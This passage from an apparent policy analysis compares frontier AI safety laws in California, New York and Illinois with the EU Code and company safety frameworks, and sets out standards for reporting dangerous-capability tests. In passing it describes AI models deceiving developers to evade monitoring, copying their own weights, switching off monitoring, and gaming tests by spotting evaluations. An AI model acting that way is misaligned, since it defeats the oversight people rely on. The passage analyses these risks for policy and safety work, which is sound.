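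Both states considered fixed limits and dropped them. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of shutting a model down in place before they began training it. The first version of RAISE would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the replacement uses California's approach. Her complaint had some force, because developers would struggle to plan for compliance if they couldn't tell in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable.

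The EU's approach falls between setting a fixed limit and relying on a company's own promise. Under the Code, developers define their own security goal, but it must at least cover non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Developers should normally hire independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. In the example above, the company that promised testing "where appropriate" would have to explain why five days was enough.

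Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have to obey the AI Act. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines in which the European Commission tells non-signatories to explain how their own measures comply and warns them that they may receive more requests for information and model access. So the Code is voluntary in a narrower sense than the White House commitments were.

California could have borrowed some of this by setting a legal minimum for a few things that don't go out of date quickly, such as stating each capability threshold in a form that outsiders can test. That would have removed the easiest ways to write an empty framework, while still leaving the choice of tests to the people who run them.

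### How fast to report an accident

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, as SB 1047 proposed. In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The start of a reporting period can matter as much as its length. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. If monitoring software raises an alarm on 1 March and investigators confirm the cause on 20 March, the deadline in New York could be 4 March, while a developer in California could argue that it had until 4 April.

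Early reports are often wrong, and writing them takes engineers away from fixing the problem. The state laws therefore ask for little at first. The developer reports the date, a short description and the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, and can amend the report later. The EU Code asks for much more. Developers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must include the root cause and what they did about it.

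The definition of an incident probably matters more than any of these deadlines. The state laws list four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

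Only the last of SB 53's categories covers a near miss. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was harmed, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state, while a signatory to the EU Code would have five days to tell the AI Office. This difference is partly deliberate, since the California legislature narrowed some of the categories to events that cause harm. But other developers could learn from near misses, which are probably far more common than disasters.

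The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. OpenAI announced it anyway. The 48-hour deadline a state panel recommended in November would not have applied unless California also changed its definition of which incidents must be disclosed.

### Free speech and trade secrets

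In the United States, a disclosure law also has to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts have been fairly lenient about required product information since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). That Supreme Court decision allows states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Other laws that compel speech usually have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few pass that test.

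*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a disclosure law can fail. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on their content policies, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that X was likely to succeed in its challenge to that part of the law. The court reasoned that the reports didn't advertise anything for sale and that they forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

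The social media companies were free to choose their own definitions, so letting developers write their own frameworks doesn't guarantee that SB 53 will survive a challenge. A developer could argue that whether its model might cause a catastrophe is also a contested question, and that the state is forcing it to publish an opinion. The state could reasonably reply that the reports concern the dangers of the company's own product, and that many of the contents, such as test results and the use of outside evaluators, are matters of fact. It could add that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing people about content moderation. SB 53 therefore looks safer than the social media law, though a court could still treat some parts of it differently from others.

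xAI's suit against California concerns a separate law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued. That refusal was not a final ruling that the law is constitutional. SB 53 is less exposed on trade secrets because it lets developers redact them.

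A law that only required certain tests or security measures would regulate what companies do rather than what they say, so it might face fewer First Amendment problems than a duty to publish. Legislators who choose disclosure because it seems gentler may end up with a law that is easier to challenge on free-speech grounds.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state AI laws, and President Trump has asked it to. His executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" also directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". In April 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. An executive order can't override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Congress was still deadlocked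 in late August 2026. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expected a national law in early 2027, after a new Congress took office.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state finds the federal rule at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal system to include independent audits, so a weaker federal rule that did not pre-empt state law would not exempt companies from audits.

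States worried about federal preemption of their AI laws have themselves limited local regulation. Illinois lets only the state regulate frontier models, and California overrides local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025. Companies that operate everywhere would benefit from a single set of rules, but the three state laws are nearly identical, which weakens the argument that developers face an unworkable patchwork.

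### Is disclosure the right place to start?

Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) that transparency is the right start. The history of SB 53 supports him on at least one point, because SB 1047, which would have required more, never became law.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles and finds partial alignment with three (security, transparency and cooperation), vague alignment with five and none with two. Its main criticism is that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, while reducing catastrophic risk takes proven capabilities, verified compliance and an institution to oversee them. SB 53 does not require audits, create a dedicated regulator or provide any power to stop a release.

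The ratings deserve some caution. SB 53 gets the lowest mark for data stewardship because it has no rules on where training data comes from, but a separate California law, which xAI is challenging, covers that. It also loses marks for not requiring companies to explain how their models reach their answers, which nobody can yet do reliably for a frontier model. The criticism on safety and accountability is stronger. The vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher in those areas, according to the analysis, so the gaps come from a political choice rather than an oversight.

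Bailey and the Stanford analysis disagree less than it seems, because a law can be a good first step and still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. It is harder to say what makes legislators take the next step, though in California the break-ins led them to do so.

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and maintain stronger security throughout development. These requirements would go beyond disclosure by regulating what companies do as well as what they report. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

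OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and many people doubted its motives. Nathan Calvin, who had followed the company's dealings over the bill, found its claim of support "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". Pranav Dixit, a journalist at Business Insider, suggested more cynically that OpenAI gets to advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down.

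The most serious charge is that the proposal would burden rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that the extra staff and monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. In 2025, it had also used the argument about burdening smaller companies against state rules, warning Newsom that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs.

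The strength of the charge depends on which companies the amendment would cover. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, companies with revenues below $500 million would be exempt, and the rivals who paid to comply would include Google and Meta, which can afford it. If the duties applied to every frontier developer, a start-up training its first very large model would need a monitoring system before it had many customers. But an escaped model can do as much damage whether or not its developer is profitable, so exempting small companies would also carry a risk. One compromise would be to require every frontier developer to report a break-in, which costs little, and only the large ones to monitor continuously.

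OpenAI's definition is also narrow because it concentrates on harm to outside organisations. If a model switched off its own developer's monitoring without attacking anyone else, the incident would count only under the existing category of deception, which also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the California legislature's session. Newsom's order of 18 September then asked state agencies to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents, which would address the gap more directly than a shorter deadline.

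## Writing a safety framework that outsiders can check

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework, so the framework's wording affects what the company is legally required to do.

A promise that outsiders can fully check answers eight questions:

1. Which risk does it cover?
2. How capable must a model be before the developer owes extra safeguards?
3. Which test shows that a model is that capable?
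4. Which safeguard must the developer then add?
5. By what date or event?
6. Who decides?
7. What evidence will the developer publish?
8. How can the developer change the promise?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects clauses from twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic has since changed its framework, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed theirs too.

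### From the risk to the safeguard

A company can't break a promise about a danger that its framework leaves out. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not models that escape human control. According to METR, Anthropic's 2025 policy covered cyber operations. The four thresholds in version 3.4 cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks.

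OpenAI worded its threshold for biological and chemical weapons fairly precisely. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defined a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Researchers could test this by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the 2021 tools, though they would still have to guess how large a difference is "meaningful". Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold depends on whether a model adds "expected harm at severe scale" in certain reference scenarios. An outsider would need the scenarios and an estimate of the harm to check that.

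xAI's framework relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which ought to make it the easiest to check. But xAI introduced them as measures that it "may utilize", and a company that may use a test can also skip it. One of Meta's scenarios asks whether small groups with low or moderate skills "can consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. A laboratory could test this if Meta specified the protocols and the success rate that counts as consistent. Anthropic openly declines to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

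Anthropic's framework is more specific about one safeguard. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises filters "at least as robust as" Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. A researcher with access to both the new filters and the original ones could attack them and compare the results. OpenAI promised "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm", which doesn't commit it to any particular safeguard.

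### From the deadline to the amendment

OpenAI did set a clear deadline for those safeguards, because it must have them before it deploys the model, and outsiders can see when a model comes out. Anthropic promises a Risk Report, which assesses the overall dangers of its models, every three to six months. The first accompanied a new version of its policy on 24 February 2026 and the second came out on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. Outsiders can check these dates. But when Anthropic uses a riskier model internally, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that the risks are significantly greater than those it has already analysed, and only Anthropic knows when it determined that.

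Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers twelve companies, only Anthropic describes in detail a post similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. An investigator who knows who decides can ask them for their reasons, but the decision still isn't independent, because a chief executive also has to worry about revenue. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

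Risk Reports must include test results for each model they cover, and since July 2026 Anthropic has promised to disclose where it has redacted them. It must get a public outside review of any report that is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust judge whether the redactions are significant. The reviewer would see almost everything and could publicly disagree, so the review could be a strong check if it happens. The trust can also request an outside review of any report, but that review may be private.

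Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. This is stricter than SB 53, which allows publication up to 30 days after a change. Even so, Anthropic could loosen a safeguard and release a model that benefits from the change on the same day.

### Rewriting a vague clause

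OpenAI's promise of "robust and effective safeguards" could be made checkable. With numbers chosen only for illustration, a new version might read:

> Before giving any customer access to a model at the High biological level, OpenAI will filter requests for help with the pathogens on a published list. An outside laboratory, named in the model report, will spend at least 200 hours trying to get around the filter. If the laboratory obtains usable instructions for more than 2 of 100 secret tasks, OpenAI will not release the model. The head of safety will sign the decision. The model report will include the hours, the score and the signature. Changes to this clause take effect 30 days after OpenAI publishes them.

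Suppose the laboratory succeeds on five tasks and OpenAI releases the model anyway. Under the original wording, OpenAI could say it still considered the risk sufficiently small, and an outsider would have to dispute that judgement. Under the new wording, the release is a breach, whatever OpenAI thinks of the remaining risk. Omitting the score from the model report is also a breach.

The new clause has weaknesses too. OpenAI could tune the filter to block the kind of tasks the laboratory uses without making the model much safer, which is why the tasks are secret. A model that passes might still be dangerous, for instance if it helps with a pathogen that isn't on the list.

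### How companies keep a way out

Undefined terms let a company and its critics read the same sentence differently, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's industry recommendations repeatedly call for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, though the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

Other clauses are clear about what the company will do but let it decide when the duty applies. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated". As long as Meta believes some mitigation might work, it has no duty to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that discretionary language like this limits what regulators can verify.

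A company can also revise a promise shortly before it would have to keep it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its ASL-3 safeguards so that they no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It first activated those safeguards the same month. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether a company changed its standard because it learned something or because it was about to miss it.

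A year later, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but it now covers only those that could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. But a model can assist a team without replacing its best scientist, so the new threshold is probably harder to reach. One remedy would be to apply the old text to any model the company has already started testing.

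Some promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that a careful company that stops alone may lose customers and influence without making the world safer. But if two companies have such clauses, each can cite the other's conduct as a reason to relax its own requirements, and neither has to prove publicly that the other is less careful.

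### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy a model that crossed a capability threshold unless the matching safeguards were in place. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the existing thresholds or had the ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 3.0 replaced this on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer show that even a malicious insider with full access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and more testing, but it doesn't promise to meet the standard it recommends alone.

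An appendix describes three scenarios in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It no longer has to do so if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

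None of these scenarios requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is probably the most dangerous one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model, but the exception applies even if the competitor hasn't released anything. Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic knows about its competitors' unreleased models.

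Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

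Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but governments had acted slowly. And a single company might not be able to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

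Critics objected more to the broken promise than to these problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that people had relied on Anthropic's commitments and that abandoning them would make future agreements between companies and governments harder, though he thanked the company for admitting the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite within Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, as had been suggested, the policy could have included that condition.

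The ambiguity of the tests seems the weakest of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise. Anthropic says it dealt with unclear cases by adding the safeguards anyway, as it did with Claude Opus 4. That costs money but keeps the promise. The argument about impossible safeguards is stronger, because a company that can't meet its own standard would have to stop for years while others carried on. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on how much Anthropic uses its position to do safety work, which is hard to measure and which Anthropic could easily overestimate.

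The rewrite did make some things easier to check. It introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty rewards outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the goals, and it describes them as public targets rather than hard commitments. Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems fair about when the company would stop, but too harsh about what it would publish.

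The rewrite also had limited legal effect. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. California can enforce the compliance framework directly, but if Anthropic broke the voluntary policy, the state would probably have to rely on the ban on misleading statements. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that the compliance framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are a reason to trust Anthropic, but they don't make its promises easier to enforce.

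### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November

Under the new policy, Anthropic considers that AI research has reached its automation threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI's contribution to research is a plausible major cause. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR published an investigation on 5 November 2026, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Readers couldn't fully check METR's finding because Anthropic had redacted much of the report.

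Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Yet it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress.

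The policy leaves unclear what Anthropic is now required to do, though one more sentence would have settled it. Apart from reviews that the trust requests, the duties to get an outside review and to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold". Anthropic could argue that no current model does, so the outside review is not yet compulsory. A critic could answer that a company that meets a threshold must have some obligation.

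On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 of its policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should, so the pause shows that the company was willing to stop, but not that the policy required it to.

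### How much detail to require

Anthropic's early experience supports its case for flexibility. Its first policy required dangerous-capability tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round three days late and said the extra time had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to put frequency ahead of quality. The first policy also called for a safety margin equivalent to scaling up a model sixfold, but nobody could measure that margin with confidence.

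Relying on fixed tests has become riskier since then. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company that promised in 2024 to rely on one test could run it honestly today, see its model pass, and learn little about how dangerous the model is.

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues expect early choices, such as how detailed frameworks should be, to shape how California manages AI risks for years. Too much detail would take away companies' freedom to improve their safety practices, and too little would leave the government with nothing to verify.

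The argument for flexibility applies mainly to tests and safeguards. A deadline, a named decision-maker and a duty to publish don't go out of date when models improve, so developers have little excuse for leaving them vague. A developer could name its current test in a dated appendix and replace it whenever a better one appears, provided that it runs both the old and new tests on the next model and publishes both results. Readers could then see whether the new test was also easier to pass.

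A developer can write a precise framework that still commits it to too little. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, therefore proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for frameworks and arrange independent checks that developers meet them. Regulators would have to decide how much help with biology from a model is too much, using the same ambiguous tests that Anthropic struggled with.

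## Reporting tests and safeguards so that readers can judge them

When a safety framework ties safeguards to what a model can do, the company has to say in a model report whether the model can do it. A sentence such as "the model gave no significant help with biological weapons" is only a conclusion. To judge it, a reader needs to know:

- which tests the company ran, and on which version of the model;
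- what tools the model had and how hard the testers tried;
- how many attempts they made;
- how well people do on the same tests;
- who ran the tests;
- which results would have led to a different decision.

SB 53 asks for less. A company could probably write the summaries it requires without giving a single score. The fuller standards are voluntary.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed one such standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting a fuller version. McCaslin and colleagues think a report needs full marks on every criterion to give outsiders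 enough information to scrutinise the tests independently. Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the standard measures only the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

Three criteria concern the link between a test and a danger. The report should say what ability the test measures and who might misuse it, such as a small group with undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000. It should say which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the company chose those scores before running the test. It should include at least one question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out, and say whether the question is typical.

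Another nine items cover how the testers built and marked the test, though no more than six normally apply at once. The report should say how many questions there were, what form the answers took, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked the answers, it should give their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often the markers agreed. If another AI model did the marking, the report should name it, describe its instructions, and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. This matters partly because some models give higher marks to models from their own family.

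The next three deal with elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The company should identify the version it tested and say whether it later released that version. It should say which safeguards were switched on and how hard the testers tried to get around them. It should also describe the prompts, the tools, and the limits on time and computing power. Without these details, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that the testers gave up early.

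Three more criteria cover the results. The report should give the average or best score, whichever is more informative, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The best score can matter more than the average because a single dangerous answer may be enough to help an attacker. The report should also show how the results changed under other conditions, such as with an extra tool.

### No successes in 20 attempts

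Suppose an outside laboratory tries 20 times to get instructions for making a pathogen past a company's filter and fails every time. The company reports that the attack "did not succeed". At 95 percent confidence, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent, because a filter that let through 14 percent of such attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of blocking all 20.

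If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 100 failures and no successes, the limit falls to about 3 percent. Getting it down to 1 percent takes about 300 attempts.

The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 14 percent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 78 percent chance of getting through at least once. At 3 percent, the chance is 26 percent. These success rates are the worst cases consistent with the tests, and the true rate could be zero in both. But if a report gives only the result "did not succeed", readers can't tell whether the test made 20 attempts or 100.

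The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do. Trying 100 slight variations on one trick may reveal less than trying 20 different methods, and an expert with a month may succeed where a novice with an afternoon fails. The report should therefore also describe the methods, the testers' skills and the hours they spent.

Ordinary benchmark scores have a similar problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions, its score could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 percent may be no better.

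### From a score to a decision

A model's score of 60 percent means little unless readers know how people do on the same test. Three STREAM criteria cover human comparisons. The company should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should give their scores, with the uncertainty, and explain any differences between their test and the model's. It should also describe the time, resources and incentives they had, because experts who rush through a test for little pay will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

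Under two other criteria, a company that made no human comparison should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. For example, it could compare a weaker model with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a ratchet effect. If each model only has to look similar to the last, abilities can rise to a dangerous level without any single comparison causing alarm.

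The last five criteria cover the decision. The company should:

1. state its conclusion and which evidence mattered most;
2. say what results would have changed the conclusion, and whether it told anyone this before testing;
3. predict how much the model's abilities might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it;
4. say how long its staff had to consider the results before release;
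5. describe any serious disagreement among them.

Committing in advance to which results would change the conclusion is probably the most valuable of these, because a company that sets its threshold after seeing the score can always set it just beyond that score.

### What three companies reported in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even on the best-documented test in each report, OpenAI at least partly met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. A report combining the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another.

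None of them met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, fully described how the testers elicited the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

Two of the omissions changed how dangerous a model looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

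OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. After the o3 report came out, SecureBio, which designed the test, published a recommendation to use a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had said which version it used, so the example is better evidence of how much a test's format matters than of any attempt to mislead.

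All three reports came out before STREAM. Two of the three assessors had helped lead the work on the standard, but the assessors let the companies challenge the marks. The assessors chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

### A 2026 report against the same criteria

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) accompanied a coding model released that February. Its biology section gives both the number of questions and human scores for three of its four tests: 108 questions on laboratory protocols, 350 on virology, and three on each of 52 protocols that experts had used themselves. On the 108 protocol questions, the model scored below the median of 42 percent among 19 scientists with PhDs. On the virology questions, it beat the median expert, who scored 22.1 percent.

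The card handles refusals well. On the remaining test, which covers practical know-how, GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI counts these responses as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which prevents refusals from making a model look less capable than it is. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and refused another 30 would count as scoring 90.

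The description of the practical know-how test also doesn't say how many questions it had. The descriptions of the two short-answer tests don't say whether people or a model marked the answers, how OpenAI recruited the experts, or how long the experts had. The scores seem to have had little to do with the biology rating. OpenAI treated the model as "High" because it had done the same for others in the GPT-5 series. That choice is cautious, but the biology section doesn't say what score would have led to a lower rating, so readers have no reasoning to check.

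The cybersecurity section explains the decision better. OpenAI used three tests, described the weaknesses of each, and said that passing all three was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had the dangerous abilities, so it applied the safeguards. The passage explaining this gives no figures for the thresholds.

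Figures would have helped, because the way OpenAI counts attempts affects the scores. In one test, models break into computer systems to find a hidden piece of text, and a challenge counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts works. A model that succeeds in 14 percent of its attempts at a challenge has an 84 percent chance of solving it by this measure. This measure suits an attacker who can retry without penalty, but it can make an unreliable model look reliable.

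For a test of attacks on web applications, OpenAI instead averaged three attempts at each of 34 challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and its predecessor 87, which OpenAI took as a sign that the new model was slightly more consistent. But the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also said the predecessor had missed the High rating because it was not consistent enough, so readers would want to know exactly where the threshold was.

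The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the set-up of its cybersecurity tests in useful detail. The testers ran the model in isolated machines using Mirror, a publicly available program that lets a model use tools. They disclosed that nobody had tuned Mirror for cybersecurity, so readers know that a determined attacker might get more out of the model. The "Limited" rating for loss of control is harder to check. It depends partly on how people will use the model and under what oversight, so readers can't recalculate it from test scores.

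### What the newer guidance covers

Two public bodies published broader advice in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January by NIST, the US standards agency, introduced a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July.

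The network wants evaluators to write down beforehand what they are trying to measure. If they change the prompts or the marking during testing, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see whether a company had kept changing a test until it got the score it wanted. Evaluators should also compare automated marks with human ones on a representative sample. ISED adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers can judge whether to seek a second opinion.

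These documents still omit much of what a reader needs. The network's guidance leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and how to interpret results. STREAM doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards or studies with human participants either, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers such as cyberattacks. Standards are therefore most developed for written exams, while companies' safety claims increasingly depend on filters withstanding attacks and agents behaving well.

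### Reports that come out late

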